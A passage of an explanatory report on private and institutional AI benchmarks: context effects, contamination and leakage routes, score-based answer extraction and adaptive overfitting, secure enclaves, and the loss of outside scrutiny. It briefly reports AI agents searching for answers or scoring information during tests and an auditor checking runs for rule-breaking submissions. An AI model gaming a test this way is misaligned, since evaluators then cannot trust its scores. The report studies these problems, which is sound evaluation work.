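Scores on institutional work can also understate a model's skill. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses "context" for information that experienced staff rely on but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, a program's maintainer remembers its past bugs, knows the code, and knows whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

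Researchers at METR tested how much this matters with five real issues from one of their own code repositories, none of which the models could have trained on. One issue contained two separate jobs, so there were six tasks. The repository's maintainers did the work, outside contractors attempted four of the tasks, and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) attempted all six. The maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's code: 1 for work they could accept as it was, 0.75 for trivial flaws, 0.25 for work that needed changes first, and 0 for work that was fundamentally wrong.

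| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.875 (o1) |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 (all three) |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0.02 (GPT-4o) |

The contractors took about 5.5 to 18.6 times as long as the maintainers. Over the four tasks, the contractors spent nearly six hours and the maintainers 35 minutes, and two of the contractors' solutions were still imperfect.

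The models did much worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. Kwa and colleagues define a model's time horizon *h* as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ turns any number into a probability and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On the researchers' main set of tasks, o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes. Five of the six repository tasks took maintainers 20 minutes or less, so o1 should have succeeded more than half the time on each, but it scored zero on every attempt at three of them. The contractors' times, all over an hour, fit the models' results better.

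Issue 11 is the clearest case. It required writing simple comments in ten files. A maintainer did this in five minutes, but no model fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. The models could certainly write comments, but they probably didn't know enough about the code to write the right ones.

The experiment is small, and the models are now old. The contractors and the models also had difficulty for different reasons. Contractors often did not know the tools or techniques in the codebase, while models could use the tools but had trouble with the wider context. The match between contractors' times and models' scores may therefore be partly a coincidence.

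METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. Commenting on METR's results, Albanie predicted that time horizons would rise sharply, partly because of a "context overhang", meaning useful information that nobody was yet giving to models. Horizons rose quickly with OpenAI's next model, o3, although that could also reflect greater skill.

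Whether missing context makes a score misleading depends on what the firm wants to measure. Failures caused by missing context are relevant if the firm wants to know whether a model could take over the work tomorrow with the existing files, but they may mostly reflect gaps in the firm's documentation if it wants to know whether the model is a capable engineer.

### Running the same tasks four ways

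An organization can partly separate these explanations by giving the same model the same tasks under four conditions, in a fresh session each time:

1. **No files.** The model gets only the instruction and has to describe a solution. This extends the closed-book probe to every task.
2. **Full files.** The model gets everything the test normally supplies.
3. **Relevant files only.** Someone who knows the answer picks out the files needed to reach it.
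4. **Altered facts.** The model gets the full files, but with changes that make the usual answer wrong.

The fourth condition is the hardest to build. *SynthWorlds* (2025) uses a related method, with two matching sets of documents and questions. One set is about real people and places, and the other uses invented names throughout. The difference between a model's scores on the two sets, KA = P(real) − P(invented), estimates how much the model gains from facts it already knows.

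For the billing bug, the firm should change the contract's billing rule, because the standard fix would still work if only the names changed. In the real contract, a customer pays the new rate on the day of the switch, so the April bill is £1,425. In the altered version, the old rate applies on that day, so the correct bill is £1,410. A model that applies the usual fix without reading the contract will get £1,425 and fail.

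Here are invented scores for one model on 100 tasks:

| Condition | Tasks solved (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| No files | 12% |
| Full files | 46% |
| Relevant files only | 63% |
| Altered facts | 41% |

Without the firm's files, the model solved 12 tasks (12%) from general knowledge, lucky guesses or memory. Even if memory played no part, solving them is little evidence that the model can use the files.

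With the full files, the model scored 46%, which is the score an organization would normally publish. The 34-point rise from the first line shows that the files matter, but the model may not have derived every solution from them. The code may have triggered recall of a public fix that the instruction alone did not.

Given **only the relevant files**, the model solved 63% of the tasks. It had failed 54 tasks with the full set of files, so this was a net gain of 17. Roughly a third of the failures therefore seem to come from trouble finding the right material or coping with too much of it. That is probably an overestimate, because handing over three files out of 3,000 also hints at where the bug is. The 37 tasks the model still failed may have needed more skill, or knowledge that isn't in any file. To tell which, staff could write a one-page briefing on how the system works, without giving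 away any answers, and rerun those tasks with it.

With altered facts, the model scored 41%, 5 points below its score with the full files. This suggests that it sometimes gave the usual answer without checking it. A drop to 15% would have meant that most of its success depended on ready-made answers. But a 5-point drop could easily be chance. If the model solved eight tasks only in the original version and three only in the altered version, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time even if the two versions were equally hard. The altered tasks may also be harder or contain contradictions, so a colleague should attempt some of both versions.

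None of this settles the argument about practice. A model trained on thousands of bug fixes may do well even when the facts are altered, because it has learned to read the contract first, but it is hard to see why that would not count as skill.

### From one organization to others

A high score at the billing firm is good evidence that the model can do similar work there, but for several reasons it might not do as well elsewhere.

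*House style* affects what counts as good work. When METR's maintainers graded the same submissions, their scores correlated at 88–91%, while those of outside contractors correlated at only 50–60%. Even experienced programmers may apply an organization's standards inconsistently if they don't know the code. The *field* matters too, and Kwa and colleagues expect time horizons to differ in areas such as law or computational biology. *Tools* can help or hurt, depending on whether the organization uses popular public software or its own.

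The *choice of tasks* may matter most. Using real work is a major strength of institutional evaluations, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. But a test should also cover all the important parts of an ability, and organizations tend to use the work that is easiest to turn into a test. The review gives a similar example from the AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

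Kwa and colleagues estimated how much one aspect of task choice matters by scoring their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or irreversible mistakes. Among tasks of the same length, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. If that held elsewhere, the same model's scores at two firms would differ by about 24 percentage points if one firm's tasks were three points messier. The researchers chose these factors partly because they expected models to struggle with them, so the estimate may be too high.

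Several organizations running a common design could measure such differences. They would use the same four conditions, time limits, model versions and grading rules, keep their own files private, and share only the scores. The score of model *i* at organization *j* would then be

score = *m* + *aᵢ* + *dⱼ* + *gᵢⱼ* + error

where *m* is the overall average, *aᵢ* is the model's general ability, *dⱼ* is how easy the organization's tasks are, and *gᵢⱼ* is how well this model happens to suit this organization. One organization can't separate *aᵢ* from *gᵢⱼ*, however many tasks it has.

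Suppose *g* typically moves a score by 8 points, and a model solves about half the tasks. With *J* organizations and *K* tasks at each, the standard error of the model's general score is √(8²/*J* + 50²/*JK*) points, ignoring *d*, which is the same for every model. For 400 tasks at one firm, this is 8.4 points. Ten times as many tasks at the same firm would reduce it only to 8.0, but spreading the original 400 over eight firms would reduce it to 3.8. The firms also have to resemble those the result is supposed to apply to, so results from eight software startups would be weak evidence about performance at hospitals.

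A shared design would also allow a direct check of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two requirements from measurement theory. Different tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). If each firm tests both debugging and report writing, models' debugging scores at one firm should track their debugging scores at other firms more closely than their report-writing scores at the same firm. If the reverse is true, the scores mostly reflect the firm's files, tools and graders. The check might also help explain disagreements like the one between Epoch's own tasks and its public index.

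Testing at more organizations would not remove every bias. If all eight firms build on the same public frameworks, a model's familiarity with those frameworks could raise its score at every firm. The scores would then be similar across firms but still overestimate how well the model would do on software unlike theirs.

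## How can a private test leak, and what protects it?

A private test can leak if somebody gets a copy of the material, or if a developer sees enough scores to infer some of the answers. Contracts and secure hardware help prevent copying, but they don't stop a developer from inferring answers from scores. An organization can prevent that only by limiting how many scores it releases and how much detail they contain.

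### Copies made before the test

Support staff, engineers and lawyers had read the billing firm's April ticket before anyone thought of turning it into a test, and any of them could have pasted it into an AI assistant.

The best-documented leak of this sort came from researchers. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová et al., 2024) reviewed papers from late 2022 to October 2023 that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. At the time, OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on what people typed into the ChatGPT website, but not on what they sent through its API (the interface that lets software query a model). Of the 212 relevant papers, 90 had used the website, exposing about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, sometimes with the correct answers.

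OpenAI could have trained on these samples, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did. The total may also be too high, because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that a paper had used a whole dataset unless it said otherwise. Still, some people whose job was to evaluate models kept using the website for months after the API came out, often because the website was free, and a support worker in a hurry is unlikely to be more careful.

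Pasted test items are also hard for a model company to filter out, because people add instructions around them and often change the wording. Balloccu and colleagues argue that the instructions can make the items more useful for training, even without the answers.

Contractors and data vendors also hold copies. MLCommons, an industry consortium, had outside providers write the prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the providers worked under strict non-disclosure terms and that MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within its working groups. An institutional evaluation may need similar terms for the outside experts who write rubrics or attempt the tasks.

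Some companies sell or license their records, as the businesses behind SWE-bench Pro's commercial set and Real-SWE did. Turing offers AI developers samples of the records behind CompanyBench. These deals are public because the buyers advertised the tests they built. A startup that sold its code only as training data would have little reason to announce the sale, and it may be free to sell the same code again. Anyone buying such a test should ask who else has a licence to the records.

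The organization may also publish the material, for example by releasing the program as open source or describing the bug in a conference talk. It should then record the publication date and use the test item only for models with earlier training cutoffs.

### Prompts on a model company's servers

To test a commercial model, the firm has to send the ticket and the code to the model company's servers, which makes the test only semi-private.

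As of January 2026, OpenAI promises not to train by default on data from its API or from the business, enterprise, healthcare and education versions of ChatGPT. A customer could still agree to share data, so the firm should check that no administrator has done so.

A company that promises not to train on data may still store it. OpenAI keeps API data for up to 30 days by default and may keep it longer for safety purposes, according to *Data Retention and Conversation Storage Practices*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Qualifying organizations can choose zero data retention for the API, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

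The safety exception matters most for tests about hacking or weapons, because their prompts are the most likely to look like misuse. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes OpenAI's preview of Private Safety Processing, a system meant to let the company monitor for risky activity while still supporting zero retention.

Other model companies set their own terms, and the firm has to check them for every model it uses, including any model that grades the answers. A grading model is the bigger risk because it usually receives the answer key as well as the question. *Open Security Benchmark* (2026), a test of cyber-defence agents, lets an organization run the grading models on its own machines, so confidential data about its security never leaves the organization.

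When the firm tests a hosted model, its questions go only to the servers of the company that runs the model. If the firm has tested only OpenAI's models, Google's servers have not received the questions. The same is true of the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which reach a company only when its hosted model takes the test. Logging which company received which item, and when, is therefore worthwhile. Items can still spread between developers, because developers train on text generated by other companies' models. Dekoninck and colleagues note that a contaminated model could pass on reworded test items this way.

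Agents have also sometimes looked for answers or scoring information during a test, so a previously secret item can still leak to the model while it works.

### When a developer tests on its own material

OpenAI's 41 research bugs and Anthropic's internal coding tasks belong to the companies that train the models. OpenAI also owns most of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that it commissioned. Secrecy from the public gives these tests no protection, so they depend entirely on the companies keeping them out of training.

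Keeping the test out of training takes more than excluding the folder that holds it, because a fixed bug leaves traces elsewhere. These include the corrected code, the messages where staff discussed the cause, the regression test someone added afterwards, and, if an engineer asked an AI model for help, the transcript. A developer that trains on its own code or its staff's AI sessions could include any of these even if it excluded the test itself. To be safe, it would have to list the traces of all 41 bugs and exclude them from every stage of training, for every new model.

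In 2024, Dekoninck and colleagues reviewed published descriptions of models and training datasets and found that only three mentioned active steps to keep test items out of the training data. They judged most model companies to be "honest-but-negligent", meaning that the companies did not cheat but took too little care. The review covered public benchmarks, and some developers have since described their checks in more detail, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview.

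Unlike outsiders, a developer holds both the test and the training data, so it can search the training data for test material. OpenAI could make its debugging score much more convincing by publishing what it excluded and what such a search found.

It would also help to know how many versions of the model OpenAI scored on the bugs before release. Rajore and colleagues observe that major developers build internal benchmarks to improve their models step by step. A test used this way can influence a model even if none of its items enters the training data.

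### What the scores give away

Suppose a developer tests 20 models, each with a true accuracy of 50%, on 200 items. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best model should score about 56.6%. If the developer reports that score, it will overstate the model's accuracy by about 6.6 points, even though nobody has seen the questions.

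The same calculation gives about 4 points for five models and 9 for a hundred. It gives between 14 and 15 points for 20 models on a test with only 41 items. Real models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, which reduces the excess. If the correlation between any two models' results is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would cut the 6.6 points to 4.7.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents developers choosing models this way on Chatbot Arena, where large companies entered several versions of a model anonymously and made only the best one public. Trask and colleagues cite its finding that one leading lab had tested 27 private versions.

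A leaderboard has the same problem even if each developer enters only one model, because readers pay most attention to the top model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this bias for 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?*. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew about 270 of the 500 tasks at random, reranked the 173 entries, and measured how much higher the winner scored on those tasks than on the full test. They repeated this 5,000 times and scaled the average difference to the size of the full test.

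The two leaders, tied at 79.2%, scored 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in this benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than that. Across all 14 benchmarks, first-place scores were too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues point out that private benchmarks have the same bias, because it comes from sampling noise.

A developer can learn more from scores by using each one to plan the next attempt. On a test with 200 yes-or-no questions and exact scores, the developer could change one answer at a time and see whether the score went up. After about 200 attempts, they would know every answer without reading a question.

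*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a more efficient attack. The attacker submits *k* sets of random answers, keeps those that got at least half right, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. On a test with *n* questions, the combined answers score above 50% by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*), but their accuracy on new questions stays at 50%. A developer that picks prompts, training settings and model versions by their scores on one test does something similar, more slowly and usually unintentionally, and the resulting rise in scores is called adaptive overfitting.

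### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

In 2015, computer scientists proposed two ways to reuse a hidden test safely by giving out less information than a full score each time.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that ordinary reuse of a hidden test set can make a useless classifier look accurate. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst picked attributes that seemed to match the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the hidden set.

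Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, compares the analyst's result on the training set with the result on the hidden set. If the two differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, the analyst gets the training result back and learns almost nothing about the hidden data. If they differ by more, the analyst gets the hidden result with noise added, which uses one unit of a fixed budget *B*. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout's reported accuracy could be off by about 4 points, but the large false gain disappeared.

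Suppose an analyst asks *m* questions and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth, with probability at least 1 − β. Dwork and colleagues proved that a hidden set of size

*n* = O( (ln(*m*/β)/τ²) · min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))} )

is large enough, provided that the training result is badly wrong fewer than *B* times. The O hides a constant factor. In words, the hidden set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the number of times the analyst is badly wrong.

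The proof does not require the first estimate to come from a training set, so a developer could give the billing firm its own forecast of the model's score, perhaps based on similar public tasks. The firm would release a noisy score only if the forecast was far from the actual score.

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. It publishes a new score only if a model beats the previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Someone submitting random answers rarely learns anything new, and each improvement makes the next one less likely.

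After *k* submissions to a test with *n* items, the Ladder's published best score is, with high probability, within O((log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)) of the true best. No method can guarantee an error below the order of (log *k*/*n*)^(1/2). Under the majority-vote attack, an ordinary leaderboard that publishes every score can have an error on the order of (*k*/*n*)^(1/2). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would multiply the ordinary leaderboard's error by 10, but would raise the Ladder's bound by at most 26%.

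The guarantee covers only the best score so far, so most developers would learn only that they had not clearly beaten it. It also weakens in some realistic cases. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a participant with *M* accounts can force the number of test items needed to grow in proportion to *M*.

Publishing scores on many separate criteria causes a similar problem, because a model can set a record on one combination of criteria without being best overall. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the test size needed grows with log *k* when the number of criteria is fixed, but with √*k* once that number reaches the order of log *k*. The paper also reports attacks on four language-model benchmarks. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the attacker falsely came first in 49% of trials. This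 rose to 95% when the leaderboard revealed task-by-task results for any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a firm would allow. But institutional evaluations often use long rubrics, and sending a developer its result on every criterion reveals much more than sending only a total score.

These guarantees require far more items than most institutional evaluations have. Even if a developer fixed 20 models in advance and never adapted to the scores, they would need 1,337 items to get all 20 scores within 5 points with 95% confidence, under the standard bound that Blum and Hardt start from. Meta's test has 132 tasks, and OpenAI's is built from 41 bugs.

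Ordinary reuse seems to do much less damage than the worst case. When Blum and Hardt ran the 1,785 submissions from a real competition through the Ladder, the rankings hardly changed because the participants had barely overfitted. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 small models and compared two ways of choosing among 30 training setups, by score on the test itself and by score on separate data. On the three benchmarks they report most fully, the average gain from using the test was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs in 20 of 24 cases. The two methods often picked the same model.

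This is reassuring, but their test sets came from pools of at least 2,767 examples, so chance probably mattered less than it would with 41 bugs. Fregonara and colleagues also found that rankings barely changed when everyone tuned on the test, but if OpenAI compared a rival's model with its own on the 41 bugs, only OpenAI could have tuned on them.

A small organization can avoid most of the problem by splitting its test items in half. Developers see scores on one half while they choose a model, and the organization uses the other half once, for the final score.

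### Contracts, local testing and retiring items

**A no-retention contract** is the least expensive protection, but it requires the most trust. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, sets typical terms for the use of its private set. The company running the model must agree to use the inputs and outputs only for the evaluation, to keep them only in the temporary logs it needs for operation, and not to train on them, mine them for data or have people inspect them. If the company cannot give an adequate guarantee, the test does not go ahead.

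The organization has to trust the model company's competence as well as its honesty, because a misconfigured logging system can accidentally break the agreement. The organization would also have trouble noticing a breach, since the only sign might be a better score from a later model, which could have many other causes.

**Running a downloadable model locally** avoids sending the test to the company that made the model. If the grading model and the agent's tools also run locally, the firm has to trust only its own staff and systems. Readers of the published result have to trust the firm, since nobody else can confirm that it ran the test properly. The leading commercial models can't be run this way.

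**Single use** means the firm retires an item after one round of testing. The score from that round stays valid even if the model company later trains on its logs, so the firm needs to trust only the people who handled the item before the test. MLCommons can do this with AILuminate because it keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed.

The drawback of using each item only once is that items run out quickly. If an organization split 132 tasks into four rounds of 33, the margin of error on a score near 50% would rise from about 9 points to 17. Testing all current models in the same round at least allows a fair comparison between them.

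**Rotation** is a compromise in which the firm regularly replaces some of the test items. It might have 100 items and replace 25 every three months, so each stays in use for a year. The firm has to trust the model companies not to train on an item during that year, but a leaked item stops affecting scores once it is replaced. New items may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change in the average score could come from the items rather than the models. The firm can check by rerunning an older model with unchanged weights, preferably on its own machines.

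**A marker string** is a long random code that the test's owner puts in every file so that developers can find those files and remove them from their training data. This protection works only if developers choose to search for the code. In their 2024 review, Dekoninck and colleagues mention only one publication that described filtering for such a string. A model that can complete the code has almost certainly trained on at least one of the files, but failure to complete it is only weak evidence that the model has not.

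Markers also get lost. An engineer who pastes 20 lines of code into a chatbot will probably leave out the header that contains the marker. During testing, the firm can leave the marker in the prompt, but then the model may detect that it is being tested. If the firm removes the marker, nothing identifies the copy in the model company's logs.

### Secure hardware and cryptography

Rajore and colleagues' TRUCE system offers two ways to test a private model on private questions without either owner seeing the other's material.

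In confidential computing, the model and the questions are sent encrypted into an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Decryption and testing happen inside, and only the results come out. EzPC uses cryptography instead. The model's owner and the test's owner each keep their own data and compute the results together by exchanging messages that look random. Neither has to trust the other with its data, but both need to know the model's architecture, and the efficient version assumes that both run the agreed program faithfully.

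Rajore and colleagues measured the time per test item against an ordinary machine run by a trusted third party:

| Model | Ordinary machine | Enclave | EzPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (text) | 1.37 ms | 1.61 ms (18% longer) | 1.32 s (965 times as long) |
| VGG16 (images) | 0.55 ms | 0.58 ms (5% longer) | 0.33 s (598 times) |
| Airavata (Hindi text) | 8.32 ms | 8.45 ms (2% longer) | 12.2 s (1,461 times) |
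| Llama-2 7B (text) | 52.98 ms | 53.54 ms (1% longer) | 12.3 s (232 times) |

The enclave adds very little overhead. EzPC would take about 17.6 hours to run Llama-2 on a test of 5,153 short passages, compared with under five minutes on an ordinary machine, and the two sides would exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data. Rajore and colleagues call this tractable, which is fair for short questions. But the language models were timed on inputs of 100 tokens, and an agent fixing a bug may process a million. At the same rate, a single task of that size would take about 34 hours, with a model far smaller than today's best.

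Enclaves have since moved beyond prototypes. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues, half of them at Google, described a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished AILuminate prompts. They call it the first use of this technology to keep both a company's frontier-class model and another organization's benchmark secret. The procedure has four main steps:

1. One party starts an enclave, and the chip produces a signed fingerprint of all the software running in it.
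2. Each party checks that the fingerprint matches the software it expects.
3. Both upload their material in encrypted form. A party may hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts can call only functions from an approved list that cannot send data out.
4. The enclave runs the test once both have approved the code, and releases the result to whoever they agreed should get it.

Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider will not collude, and that the software inside has no serious flaw. In this test, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model. Google's own service verified the fingerprint, and some of its code was proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or restrict it to approved functions. They knew this and accepted it. For now, the arrangement still requires a good deal of trust in Google, though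 less than sending the prompts to its ordinary servers would.

Enclaves also don't stop scores from revealing information about the test, so limits on repeated testing still matter. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review are now bigger obstacles to such tests than computing costs. The model's owner must also agree to take part, which a billing firm with 300 employees may find hard to arrange.

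## What is lost when outsiders cannot inspect the test?

Outsiders mainly lose the chance to find errors in the test. If they can't read its tasks, they can't spot the faulty ones, rerun the test, question which tasks were included or compare its scores fairly with another organization's. The organization can restore some of this scrutiny by publishing parts of the test or letting an independent body read it.

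### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA) was a set of 20 research and engineering problems from inside OpenAI. Each had delayed a major project by at least a day and taken a team more than a day to solve. The model received the code and the experiment records and had to explain what had gone wrong, such as why a system had suddenly slowed down.

Scores were always low. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored about 8% in late 2025, up from about 2% for GPT-5. OpenAI called this increase "meaningful gains" and reported that a later coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, performed on par with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2-Codex's score as 8.33%, still the highest on the test. In the next card, for GPT-5.5, the best of the three models OpenAI compared was GPT-5.3-Codex, at 5.8%. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5 scored 1.7%.

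OpenAI used these results and those of other tests to rule out High capability in AI self-improvement, which it defines as matching a "performant mid-career research engineer". Mowshowitz noted the drop to 1.7%, little improvement on two other tests and a substantial gain on a fourth, and concluded there had been no step change.

The changes in OPQA scores were weak evidence either way. With one attempt at each of 20 problems, every score would be a multiple of 5%, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts. The scores of 8.33%, 5.8% and 1.7% all fit six attempts per problem, which would mean 10, 7 and 2 successes out of 120. All ten of GPT-5.2-Codex's successes could have come from two problems, and only OpenAI could look up which problems the models had solved. Even if every attempt were independent, two equally good models would split nine successes at least as unevenly as 7 to 2 about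 one time in six.

In July 2026, OpenAI dropped the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that a review had found some problems "not solvable under test conditions", which made the results harder to interpret. The card does not give the number of unsolvable problems. OpenAI's staff had solved all 20 problems as part of their work, so the model's files presumably lacked something that the staff had used.

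Unsolvable problems lower the highest possible score. If *u* of *N* problems are unsolvable, a perfect model scores 1 − *u*/*N*, and a model that scores *s* on the whole test scores *s*/(1 − *u*/*N*) on the solvable problems. Suppose, hypothetically, that 8 of OPQA's 20 problems were unsolvable. A perfect model would then score 60%. Counting only the solvable problems, GPT-5.2-Codex's score would rise from 8.33% to 13.9%, and GPT-5.5's from 1.7% to 2.8%.

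OpenAI's conclusion about High capability probably still holds. GPT-5.2-Codex would have solved half of the solvable problems only if at least 17 of the 20 were unsolvable. But faulty problems make a model look less capable than it is, which is the worse kind of error for a safety test. In the invented example, a later model could have solved every solvable problem and still scored only 60%, and OpenAI might have concluded that it was short of the threshold.

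OpenAI published OPQA results in at least four system cards before it reported the fault. The last of them contained one possible clue, GPT-5.5's median score of 50.5% on the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, the set of 41 bugs that OpenAI kept when it dropped OPQA. But OPQA's problems may have been harder, and an outsider had no way to tell.

### Errors that outsiders cannot find

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems, had more widespread faults. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and early human reviews suggested that about one in 20 needed correcting, according to the technology blog Digital Applied (2026). In May 2026, Epoch announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. It released a new version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the final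 share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, so these errors affected scores for about a year and a half. Secrecy did not cause the errors. Epoch considers the error rate comparable to that of other major benchmarks such as ImageNet, a public collection of images. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro also found many broken tasks.

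When a test is private, only people with access to it can look for errors. OpenAI, which did not build SWE-Bench Pro, could audit its public tasks but could not have audited the 276 commercial tasks unless Scale AI had shown it the private code. If Epoch had published the FrontierMath answers, mathematicians anywhere could have checked them, and some would probably have found mistakes sooner. Instead, that work fell to Epoch and the few people it allowed to see the problems.

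### Eight hidden tasks and a forecast

The choice of tasks can matter as much as their accuracy. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. The model under test decides what to try, and a fixed coding model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn withhold the eight tasks to avoid contamination.

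They recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same limits, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. A model's score is its compute multiplier:

multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a result ÷ computing time the model needed to reach the same result

A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

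Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into a published forecasting model, which raised the probability of a "taste-only singularity" from 51% to 88%. In that scenario, better research judgment is enough by itself to make AI progress faster and faster. They call the result a naive extrapolation and list its assumptions, but the increase still depends on eight tasks that other researchers cannot read.

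The multipliers for individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so most of the uncertainty in a model's average comes from which tasks are in the set. The published intervals account for this variation only if the eight tasks are like a random draw from the work that matters. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote all the tasks themselves, chose ones with quick and clear scoring, and limited them to a single chip. They warn that these choices may make models look better at real AI research than they are. Readers can't estimate the size of any such bias without seeing the tasks.

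The owner of one private test examined a weakness in it by hiding the scoring method from the model on four tasks, since real research problems rarely come with one. The multipliers of two Claude models fell to roughly half or less of their usual values, although with only four tasks the drops were not statistically significant. A private test's owner can run checks like this, and if the tasks were public, other researchers could try different variations.

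Outsiders cannot repeat the checks for cheating either. An auditor built on Opus 5.5 searched every run for submissions that broke the rules, and Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed the flagged ones by hand. It flagged none of the official submissions from the current leading models. But Opus 5.5 was also the best-scoring model, and checking only the flagged submissions could not reveal any the auditor had missed. With the tasks and the full logs, another team could check for missed violations fairly cheaply by running a different auditor.

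### Scores that do not compare

Two companies might each report that a model solved 60% of their internal bugs, and nobody could tell which model was better, because one company's bugs may be harder and the test settings may differ. The Decoder describes research in which the same model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, depending on the settings. Anyone can remove that difference on a public test by running both models with the same settings, but only the owner of a private test can do so.

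Mowshowitz suggests that AI companies run all of one another's tests, which would make their scores comparable. A reader replied that tests become more likely to leak into training data as more organizations handle them. Both points seem right, and the second probably applies most to evaluations built from an institution's private files, which may be trade secrets as well as test questions.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a test is any good. In October 2026, Epoch published four new reviews of benchmarks, rating one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and Mantell and Stewart report that four other benchmarks lacked enough information for a verdict. A benchmark can lack documentation for reasons other than secrecy, and those four may be sound, but it would be unwise to assume so when Epoch found three of the four it could judge to be flawed.

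### Who owns the questions

OpenAI commissioned 300 of FrontierMath's problems and owns them. Under the terms described in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI can see the problems and solutions, except for 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch can test any company's models on the full set and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. A rival such as Google can therefore learn its model's score but can't check whether the questions were sound.

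Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that OpenAI was involved. It got permission only after the benchmark was public, before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and even then it did not explain who owned the problems or could see them. Many of the mathematicians who had contributed problems did not know these details. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open with them and promised to disclose funding and data access from the start in future. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said publicly that the company had not trained on the problems and had downloaded them only long after it finalized o3's training data.

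That may well be true, but outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for it. The 50 held-back solutions allow a partial check. If an OpenAI model did much better on the other 250 problems than on these 50, and other companies' models did not, that would suggest that access had helped. But for a model that solves about half the problems, the margin of error on the difference between the two sets is about 15 percentage points, so a smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI also has the 50 questions and could pay mathematicians to answer them.

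### The case against private curators

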